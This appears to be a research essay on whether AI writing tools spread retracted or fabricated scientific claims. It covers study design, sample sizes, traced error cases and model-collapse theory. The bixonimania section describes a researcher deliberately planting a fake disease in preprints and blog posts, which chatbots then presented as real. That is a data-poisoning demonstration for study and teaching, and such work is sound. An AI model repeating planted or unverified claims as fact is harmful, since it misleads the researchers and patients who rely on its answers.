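A comparison of papers written with and without AI tools would have to stay within one field, because AI use varies widely between fields. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) estimated that authors had revised 18% of abstracts in finance with GPT, 11% in biology and 3.5% in mathematics. In a comparison across fields, a field with many retractions and heavy AI use would make AI tools appear to increase citations to retracted work even if they had no effect.

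The type of paper and the length of its reference list also matter. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, papers that cite retracted work have a median of 51 references, against 34 for papers that don't. Reviews make up 12% of the papers with no retracted references and 70% of those with five or more. AI-assisted papers may also have longer reference lists. In *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, a paper with twice as many references had about two percentage points more AI-generated text, after controlling for author, journal and subfield.

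The same analysis shows why researchers need to match authors by experience and country. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of AI-generated text rose by about 6.6 percentage points for first authors in non-English-speaking countries and about 4.6 points for those in English-speaking ones. Less established scientists may also cite differently for reasons unrelated to software. Paper mills may use language models and also cite one another's retracted papers, so the researchers could run the analysis with and without papers that show signs of coming from a mill.

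The measure of AI use must not depend on the reference list, because researchers who treated fabricated references as the sign of AI would select the most careless authors, who would unsurprisingly also cite retracted work. Wording is a better measure. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes how Mathijs de Vaan and his colleagues had a language model rewrite arXiv abstracts from before November 2022. They used the differences in wording between the two versions to estimate whether a person or a model had written a later abstract.

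Researchers can't tell from a paper's wording whether a model chose any of its references. To separate authors who used AI to find papers from those who used it only for editing, researchers could ask them how they searched or, with their consent, analyse their usage logs. If AI tools increase citations to retracted work mainly by suggesting papers, the increase should appear in the first group but not the second.

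A study also needs the date of the retraction and the dates on which the citing paper was submitted and published, as Manusights' *Cited after retraction* (2026) explains. A retraction was certainly available for the author to find only if it came before submission. This matters a lot in practice because median times from submission to publication range from 70 to 558 days, according to Enago. Publishers don't always release submission dates, so the study would have to leave out some journals. Manusights withdrew its own published figures, from a sample of 38,350 papers, in September 2026 because it had not released the table behind them.

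Finally, someone would have to read the passages that cite retracted papers because, as Mohasel Arjomandi notes, a citation link doesn't show whether the author relied on the retracted finding. An AI tool that led authors to write "this trial was later retracted" would raise the number of citations while helping readers. The people who read these passages for the study should not know which papers were AI-assisted. The main result should be the share of papers that cite retracted work at least once without noting the retraction, rather than the total number of such citations, because one famous paper can dominate a total.

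### How many papers it would need

Few papers cite retracted work, so the study would have to be large. Let *p*₁ be the share of ordinary papers with an unflagged citation to retracted work and *p*₂ the share of AI-assisted papers. The usual formula for the number of papers in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if no difference existed, a study would still report one by chance one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study would detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five.

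Nobody knows *p*₁ under these strict definitions. A value of 1% lies between the 0.5% in Mohasel Arjomandi's data for 2000 to 2023 and the 1.4% from Cabanac and Weber-Boer's counts for 2024. Counting only retractions that came before submission would lower this value, perhaps to 0.5%.

| Ordinary papers | AI-assisted papers | Papers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.2% | about 43,000 |
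| 0.5% | 1% | about 4,700 |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | about 86,000 |

The smaller differences are more realistic if the study identifies AI use from wording. Suppose using AI to find references doubles the rate from 1% to 2%, but only a fifth of the papers with AI-like wording come from authors who used it that way. The rate for all papers with AI-like wording would then be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.2%. A study of 2,300 papers per group would probably miss this difference, even though AI had doubled the rate among authors who used it to find references.

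A sample of 43,000 papers per group is feasible, since nearly a million biomedical articles came out in 2024. The reading would also be manageable, because at rates of 1% and 1.2%, software would pick out about 950 papers that cite retracted work without noting the retraction, plus a smaller number that acknowledge it.

Finding papers written without AI may be harder. Holzwarth and colleagues saw signs of AI in 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025, so the remaining papers may come from unusual authors. Papers from 2023 and 2024 would make a better comparison group, but a study of them would test the tools of those years. Queen and Zou have shown how quickly findings about language models go out of date.

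A randomised experiment would avoid both problems. Researchers could ask volunteers to write short literature reviews on topics known to include retracted papers, and randomly choose who may use a current AI tool. Far more than 1% of such reviews would cite a retracted paper. If 10% did so without the tool and 20% with it, about 200 reviews in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply only to topics with many retractions, but it would show whether the tool itself changed what people cite.

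## Has an error travelled from papers into models and back?

Investigators can trace a few errors from one text to another because they are so odd that two people are unlikely to make the same one independently. Citation counts can't show the route a particular error took. To complete the loop, an error would have to pass from a paper into a training corpus or search index, then into a model's answers, and then into a new paper. Investigators have documented each step for at least one error, but no published case appears to cover all of them for the same error.

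### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, unlike scanning electron microscopy, which is a standard way to take pictures of very small structures. In November 2022 a Russian chemist who comments on PubPeer under a pseudonym pointed out the phrase in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater (Retraction Watch, 2025). Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who hunts for fraudulent papers, searched Google Scholar for the phrase and found several more examples. Most of the papers had authors from Iran.

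Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a two-column 1959 article, in which "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would join the two. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced this error to scans of two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

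They found a second possible origin. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the nonsense phrase in English captions and abstracts. Both papers predate OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), the earliest model that Snoswell and colleagues found repeating the phrase.

To find out which models had learned the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", researchers entered snippets of the original papers and looked at how each model continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, and the error persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations were all the nonsense phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

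Snoswell and colleagues concluded from public information about these models' training data that the most likely source was Common Crawl, an enormous collection of web pages. GPT-3's training data included it, while GPT-2's and BERT's did not. But GPT-3 is more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so GPT-2 might have failed the test even if its training data had contained the phrase. Common Crawl is too big for most researchers to search, and the conclusion rests on comparing the models, not on finding the misread page in the collection.

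A model may pass a completion test without having been explicitly trained on the text, according to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). That matters less for a phrase this strange, since a model is unlikely to produce it by chance. The choice of prompt is a more serious limit. Snoswell and colleagues prompted the models with snippets from the affected papers, which a researcher asking a chatbot to describe how she imaged a sample wouldn't do, and they did not report how often the models used the phrase in reply to ordinary requests.

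By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Nobody has shown that any of their authors got it from a model. The wastewater paper matched a Farsi advertisement on Telegram that offered places on its author list, so it may have come from a paper mill. Mills can copy sentences from one paper to the next without a language model. The paper also came out before ChatGPT, although GPT-3 was available by then. Snoswell and colleagues report that the phrase became more common in the 2020s. Either models spreading the phrase or mills reusing a translation mistake would explain the increase.

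Publishers disagreed about what to do. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review, irrelevant references and "nonstandard phrases". MDPI corrected another paper to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended a 2024 paper in *Industrial Crops and Products*. The journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The sample was cellulose made by bacteria, which Magazinov noted is hardly a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction.

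The case has since become harder to study because news reports now contain the phrase too. A model trained after early 2025 may have learned it from an article explaining that it is nonsense. Testers would need to check whether such a model uses the phrase as the name of a real technique, not just whether it can complete the phrase.

### Bixonimania, an invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, planted an error to show her students how information gets into language models, she explained in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She made up "bixonimania", a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

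One of these preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial in "fifty made-up individuals". It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and sorts the participants into skin types Q to Z, although the scale runs from I to VI. Its funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation and the University of Fellowship of the Ring. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". Three of the nine references must also be fake, because their titles include the invented disease.

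Osmanovic Thunström then described symptoms to chatbots. They first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini treated the disease as real, according to the technology news site Futurism. ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

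Nobody had used the name in this sense before, so the answers must come from the planted texts, directly or through something that quoted them. It is less clear whether the models got the material through training or through web search. Osmanovic Thunström points to Common Crawl and training, but she also told Scientific American that she noticed "immediately" that models had picked up the posts and preprints. Training and releasing a new model takes months, while a search engine can index a page within days. Perplexity and Copilot both search the web before they answer. Retrieval therefore explains the early answers at least as well as training does, and she acknowledges that models now take in live information from the internet.

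Bixonimania also appeared in a paper published in *Cureus* in November 2024, about six months after the planted preprint. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. In the discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the preprint.

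*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the editors no longer trust the paper's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server did not take down the preprint until 10 April 2026. *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) now describes it as fabricated content. For almost two years, anyone building a corpus or an index could have collected it as an ordinary preprint.

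The citation proves that at least one invented disease got past authors, reviewers and editors, but not that a chatbot was involved. The preprint's title included "periorbital hyperpigmentation", a medical term for dark circles, so the authors could have found it online with an ordinary search. The reference list gives the full title, including the joke, which shows only that someone copied it correctly.

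Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* paper made models more confident that the disease existed, because a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. That would mean the error had passed from a paper back into models, but she did not describe comparing the same model's answers before and after November 2024. Models and their search tools also changed over those months.

Bixonimania also differed from a retracted finding in what a search would return. Until journalists exposed the hoax, almost every page about the disease presented it as real, whereas a search for a retracted drug trial may return other trials of the same drug, reviews and perhaps the retraction notice. The experiment shows how easily a false claim can spread when little else has been written on the subject, so it is a poor measure of how a false claim fares in a large literature.

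### Fabricated references that other papers cite

Fabricated references have spread from paper to paper since before chatbots existed. The best-traced example is an article that someone made up to illustrate Elsevier's preferred reference format, and that real papers then started to cite. Newspapers reported about 400 citations in 2017, and *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) counted more than 500. Some authors may have left the sample in place when they filled in a template, while others may have copied it from earlier papers.

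In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay discusses another nonexistent paper, which had 43 citations in Google Scholar. The count alone can't show whether a person or a model invented the paper. Tay argues that such references are older than language models.

Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in bibliographies, so it can make invented references look real. Information Matters describes a researcher who searches for an invented title, finds an entry and concludes that the work exists. She may then cite it, which raises the citation count that the next searcher sees. A chatbot that searches the web could make the same mistake.

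The same effect can mislead auditors. Zhao and colleagues applied a three-citation rule to such entries, which would count a fabricated reference with 43 citations as a real paper. Their estimate is therefore most likely to miss the fabricated references that have spread furthest.

Two papers may contain the same fabricated reference because one author copied it from the other, or because both asked a model about the same topic and received the same invention. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know which paper appeared first and find some sign that the later authors had seen it, such as a shared misprint or a citation to it.

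Investigators usually have to guess whether a model produced an error, but one of the citing paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the garbled reference to Guillaume Cabanac's work came from ChatGPT. The model had probably learned about Cabanac's real preprint in training or found it in a search, then got the details wrong. Google Scholar counted the reference as a citation, so the error went from a model into a paper and then into a search index. Nobody has reported that another model or author picked it up from there.

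### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Ordinary retracted papers can reach models through Wikipedia, because companies commonly train on its text and search tools often return its pages. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, measured the first step, from paper to Wikipedia. They found 1,181 citations to 833 retracted papers across 900 pages of the English edition, and went through more than 800,000 revisions of those pages to see when each citation was added and what happened to it.

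Editors had added 608 of these citations before the retraction and 237 afterwards without a warning in the text. The other 336 mentioned the retraction from the start. Of the 845 citations that initially had no warning, editors had removed 464 by October 2024 and added a warning to 103, which left 278 (32.9%) uncorrected.

Shi and colleagues found that the median time to correction was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years, measured from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page. They excluded the 83 citations that editors had corrected before the retraction and accounted for those still uncorrected when the study ended. The median was about 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. Editors corrected citations faster when the paper had attracted attention on Twitter, and more slowly when it had many academic citations.

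A company that copied Wikipedia once a year would copy a typical uncorrected citation three or four times. Later corrections would not change those copies or the models trained on them.

How a company prepares the text affects what a model would learn from such a page. Shi and colleagues counted a correction only if a reader could see it in the main text. RetractionBot also marks retracted papers, but mostly in the reference section. If a company removes the references, as the makers of the peS2o corpus largely did with scientific papers, it removes the bot's warning but leaves the claim in the text. If it keeps them, some of the 278 citations that Shi and colleagues counted as uncorrected still carry the bot's label.

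In the 464 removals, editors may have deleted the citation but kept the sentence it supported, with another source or with none. Shi and colleagues tracked only the citations, so some of these pages may still contain the discredited finding without any reference that could reveal where it came from.

The study describes Wikipedia's use as training data but did not test a model, so it doesn't show that any model repeated a claim because of Wikipedia. Only about half of the citations in its analysis of correction times were to papers retracted for fraud or error, and some of the other papers may report sound results. There were also only 278 citations, which is very few for a site with millions of articles. By a rougher count, pages with an unflagged retracted paper had received more than 250 million views by October 2024, but that total includes readers who never reached the sentence citing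 the paper.

### Why an ordinary retracted claim is hard to trace

The cases leave different gaps:

| Case | Into a corpus or search index | Into a model's answers | Into new papers | From a model into a paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Inferred | Shown, with snippets as prompts | Shown | Inferred, with rival explanations |
| Bixonimania | Shown, but training and search are hard to separate | Shown | Shown for one paper | Not shown |
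| Elsevier's sample reference | Not tested | Not tested | Shown for over 500 papers | Began before chatbots |
| Cabanac's garbled reference | Shown, after publication | Shown by an author's account | Shown | Shown by an author's account |
| Retracted papers on Wikipedia | Shown as far as Wikipedia | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Most of what investigators could establish depended on errors with unmistakable wording. Every search result for "bixonimania", for example, goes back to the same hoax. A retracted claim such as "green coffee extract reduces obesity" uses ordinary words that don't reveal its source. An author who writes that sentence in 2026 may have taken it from the retracted paper, a review that cites it, a news article, a Wikipedia page or a chatbot, and may not remember which.

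For this reason, the lack of a traced case says little about how often the loop occurs. Let *N* be the number of papers that repeat a retracted claim because a model supplied it, and *d* the chance that someone traces any one of them. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody has traced any is

(1 − *d*)^*N*

Suppose there are 10,000 such papers, and investigators can trace one in 100,000. The chance of no traced case is then about 90%, compared with 100% if no such papers exist. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would lower the probability of the 10,000 papers only from 50% to about 47.5% after learning that there are no traced cases. The numbers are invented, but the absence of traced cases is weak evidence whenever *N* × *d* is well below one. For a nonsense phrase, *d* is close to one because a search engine finds nearly every example, so the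 22 papers are probably most of those that Google Scholar covers.

The traced cases are also not a reliable guide to the untraced ones. Editors and reviewers are more likely to notice a strange phrase than a plausible sentence about a drug, which suggests that ordinary errors get through more easily. But plausible retracted claims often have competing evidence that a model may also have learned, while an invented disease has none. These differences would have opposite effects on how easily an error spreads, and nobody has measured either.

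A few retracted papers do contain a distinctive name that can be searched for. The paper on the forged cheetah fossil, for example, described a new species, whose formal name is seldom used for anything else. Retracted papers that introduced a new gene function, compound or measuring scale may have left similar traces. Investigators could search recent papers for such names, set aside those that mention the retraction, and ask the remaining authors where they found the claim. Some would not know, but the search would start from real discredited findings instead of a typing error or a hoax.

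## What does research on model collapse predict?

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained over several generations on the output of earlier models. It is the best-known theoretical reason to expect AI-written papers to damage later models. The theory predicts that rare content disappears first. The correction of a popular discredited finding is often rarer than the finding itself, so collapse is more likely to remove the correction than the error. Whether models spread a false claim further depends on which of the conflicting claims they repeat, and most research on collapse doesn't examine this.

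### The original experiment

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. They started with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments) and had the model write the 64 tokens after each block. This gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

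The researchers tested each model on real Wikipedia text and calculated its perplexity, a score that rises as predictions get worse. The first model scored 34. When they discarded the original articles after the first round, later models scored 20 to 28 points worse. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each round, the models got only slightly worse.

Later models produced more of the text that had a high probability under the first model, and also some text that the first model would never have produced. The ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

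Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations. The main one is statistical error, which occurs because a finite sample can miss rare cases, and the next model can't learn what the sample doesn't contain. A model may also be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The third kind comes from the training procedure, whose biases remain even with unlimited data.

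The way the models generated text may also have contributed. The researchers used beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation, instead of sampling from all possible ones. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) compared the two methods in a similar experiment with GPT-2. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average number per passage had risen from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling.

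### Why variety disappears

The simplest example of collapse uses a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is defined by its mean and variance. A researcher draws *n* numbers from the true distribution and fits a curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The researcher then draws *n* new numbers from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats the process.

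The maximum-likelihood variance is slightly too small on average, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean instead of the true one. Each round multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/*n*), so after *t* rounds

expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* × original variance

With *n* = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

A few runs with a large variance raise that average. In the median run, only about 13% of the variance is left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the typical run is a better guide than the average, because a developer trains only one series of models.

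Correcting the bias in the variance estimate slows the loss of variance but doesn't prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability one even when every round uses the unbiased estimate, which is right on average. After 100 rounds with *n* = 100, about 36% of the original variance remains in the median run.

They also proved that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, traced this growth to random shifts in the mean from round to round, rather than to the loss of variance. A series of models could therefore lose variety and accuracy for separate reasons.

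The same loss affects individual documents. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, and someone builds the next corpus by drawing a million times at random from the first, with repeats allowed. A document that appears once has about a 37% chance of being left out. The chance is 14% for a document that appears twice and less than one in 20,000 for one that appears ten times. A claim that hundreds of papers repeat will almost certainly survive, while a retraction notice that appears once could be gone after a single round.

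If the process continues long enough, one item takes over the whole corpus. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of a given item taking over equals its starting share, so a common error is more likely to survive than a rare correction. Schaeffer and colleagues add that a complete takeover would be extremely slow, because the expected number of rounds grows with the size of the corpus. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing a takeover, although rare items can disappear long before then.

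### Keeping the old text

Real training corpora accumulate data rather than replace it, because older text stays on the internet after a model is trained. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the old data in each round and adding the new data to it.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, later models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When the researchers instead added each model's output to the earlier data, later models did as well as the first or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this test were also synthetic.

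Their mathematical result concerns linear regression. A model learns to predict a number from *d* inputs, using *T* observations per round, and random noise with variance σ² affects every observation. An earlier paper by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that if new data replace old, the test error after *n* rounds is

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the data accumulate, it is

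σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times that of the first model if each new batch replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. Accumulation adds less error because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch, for example, is a tenth of the data when it arrives, which divides its effect on the prediction by ten and its effect on the squared error by a hundred.

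The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it exactly.
- The inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and there are at least *d* + 2 observations per round.
- Each round reuses the same inputs and adds the same number of observations.
- The noise is independent from round to round and averages zero.
- The original data stay in the corpus.

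The last assumption matters because if each model learns only from synthetic data, error keeps growing even when the dataset gets larger every round, though only in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. The assumption of linearity seems to matter less, since *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other kinds of model.

A bounded error can still be large. If *T* is much larger than *d*, ten batches of real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of the first model's. Ten accumulated batches, nine of them synthetic, leave it at 1.55 times the first model's, or about fifteen times the error with the same amount of real data. Training on the one real batch alone would have given a lower error.

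A stable average error also does not guarantee that rare content survives. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of celebrities' faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Corrections to scientific claims could disappear in the same way without much effect on a model's average error.

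### Small amounts of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their analysis, which also uses linear regression, even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. With abundant data, the extra error is approximately

*p*₂² × tr Δ

where *p*₂ is the synthetic share of the data and tr Δ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. The extra error doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

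At a synthetic share of 1%, the extra error is 0.01% of the mismatch, which may be too small to notice. It would be 4% of the mismatch at a share of 20%, and 25% at a share of 50%. Collapse in this sense means that more data eventually stops helping, but the model can still be useful.

This result is compatible with Gerstgrasser's because the two papers assume different kinds of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues add random noise in each round, which largely averages out over many batches. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic data are wrong in a consistent direction, so averaging can't help. A discredited finding that many papers repeat is a consistent error. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data from a distribution that differs from the real one, so their result would apply equally to mistaken papers written without a language model.

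Work from 2026 has not settled how much human data is enough:

| Paper | Setting | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) | Repeated fitting of normal distributions | Any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, and even a shrinking share can, if it shrinks slowly |
| *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) | Geometric analysis of training on mixed data | Preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied |
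| *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) | Image generators trained on a mix of fresh and synthetic data | A single source of error in the generator is enough to make it drift steadily away from the real data |

The first two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A guarantee that collapse never happens describes the outcome after indefinitely many rounds. The same paper finds that the estimated mean approaches the truth more slowly with less real data, so more real data still helps over any practical number of rounds. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir showing that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

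The largest experiment with language models covers only one generation. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. The synthetic text was either web pages rephrased by a model or new text in the style of a textbook. Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same score five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Models trained only on textbook-style text did clearly worse, which is consistent with the theory of collapse.

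AI-assisted papers probably include both rephrased and newly generated text, since some authors use a model to polish their own draft and others have it write whole passages. The favourable result for rephrased text is weak evidence about discredited findings, because Kang and colleagues scored the models on how well they predicted text, not on whether their statements were true. Training on a fluent paraphrase of a retracted paper could improve a model's score and still spread the paper's discredited claim.

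Another possible defence is to filter synthetic data before training. Dohmatob and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet rigorously studied how well such filters work. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines this defence. Schaeffer and colleagues found a weak point in a related proposal, in which a model edits human text instead of writing its own. The proof that this prevents collapse assumes that the number of edits falls by a fixed proportion in each generation, but in the proposal's own experiment with GPT-2, the number fell only slightly.

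### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some researchers apply the term to any increase in error. Other definitions require that error grow without limit, that variety fall towards zero, that rare content vanish, or that the model start producing things that never occurred in the real data.

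The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment with a face generator, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

The error that Gerstgrasser's formula predicts can also count as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition, an error that stays below 1.64 times the first model's is still collapse, because the same amount of natural data would have reduced it to a small fraction of the first model's error.

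Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models trained on growing collections of real and synthetic data will not get catastrophically worse. Two of them, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so they are not neutral in the dispute. But even they expect some rare content to disappear, which is what matters most for corrections. They consider it unclear how much will disappear and how quickly. They also note that, as far as they know, nobody had worked out how keeping old data affects any kind of collapse other than a rise in average error.

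### Common errors and rare corrections

All this research treats the original human data as the truth and measures how far later models depart from it. The scholarly literature contains discredited findings, so a model that avoided collapse completely would still repeat them as often as human authors do. Preserving text from before ChatGPT would help keep errors introduced by models out of a training corpus, but not the discredited claims that researchers were already citing uncritically.

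If collapse did occur, it would remove some errors along with much else. A false claim from a single obscure paper could disappear because it is rare. A popular one would probably survive, and the evidence against it would be more likely to disappear than the claim itself. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan similarly argues that science would lose its null results, failed replications and carefully qualified claims. For many retracted papers, collapse could not remove the retraction notice because the training text never contained it.

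Whether a model repeats a claim in a particular answer depends on how common the claim is among texts on the same subject, rather than in the corpus as a whole. Several models learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" even though it is extremely rare.

The theory of collapse also doesn't explain what a model learns when its training texts contradict one another. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would assign the right answer a probability of 50%.

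A model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer 59% of the time when the wrong answers were random mistakes, but 49% of the time, showing no preference, when they all followed one consistent false rule. The contrast held in models with up to 3 billion parameters, although models slightly favoured the truth over one false rule that was constructed differently. Krestnikov also replaced names consistently throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and the models didn't favour the true version.

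If this carries over to large models, scattered mistakes in the literature should partly cancel out, while a discredited finding that many papers state in the same way should not. But the models studied were trained on artificial corpora and had no information about which sources to trust. A commercial model trained on journals, news and encyclopedias has more information for judging sources.

### When models favour the majority

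A false claim becomes more common only if models repeat it more often than it appears in their training text. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a dataset of photographs of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses, two-thirds of them labeled "nurse". A model that samples its answers labels two-thirds of new photographs "nurse", so the proportion stays the same. A model that always picks the likeliest answer labels all of them "nurse", which increases the majority if those labels enter the next training set.

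They saw this happen with real photographs. In categories where about 70% of the labels were female, such as cooking, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which models labelled 80% of the new photographs, the figure was 97%. The first model therefore added about 20 percentage points, and feedback added about 7. In another test, where half of the images showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds.

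Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on the growth. If people add *m* new examples in each round and models add *k*, the total distortion can't exceed

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ

where δ is the most by which a model's answers differ from its own training data at the start. If models supply 80% of the new material, the distortion can reach at most five times δ, and if they supply half, twice δ. A steady supply of human text therefore keeps the distortion bounded. But the formula assumes that the new human examples have the same proportions as the old ones. If people go on repeating a discredited finding, their contributions hold it near its original share and do nothing to reduce it.

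### An illustration with one claim

A simple calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Let *p* be the share of statements on some question that repeat a false claim, while the rest give the correction. In each round, new text makes up 20% of the enlarged corpus, and *f*(*p*) is the share of that new text that repeats the claim. The next share is

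0.8*p* + 0.2*f*(*p*)

If models repeat the claim as often as it appears in their training text, *f*(*p*) = *p* and the expected share never changes. Chance would still move the actual share up or down a little, as in the bell curve example.

Now suppose that models favour the majority, according to

*f*(*p*) = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

If 80% of the existing statements repeat the claim, 94% of the models' new statements do. The share in the corpus rises from 0.80 to 0.83 in one round. People can slow or reverse the increase by writing corrections or by filtering false statements out of the new text before training:

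| What happens to the new text | Share after 1 round | Share after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Models repeat the claim in proportion | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Models favour the majority | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Same, but a tenth of new text is human corrections | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Same, but a quarter of new text is human corrections | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Models favour the majority, and a filter removes half of the new false statements | 0.82 | 0.95 |
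| Same, but the filter removes 90% of them | 0.76 | 0.18 |

Small amounts of correction or filtering can fail to reduce the false claim's share at all. If corrections make up a tenth of the new text, the share climbs to about 0.89 and stays there. Above roughly 17%, corrections eventually eliminate the claim, however common it was at the start. Filtering also has a threshold, because favouring the majority turns odds of 4 to 1 for the claim into 16 to 1. A filter therefore has to remove three-quarters of the new false statements just to keep the share at 0.80.

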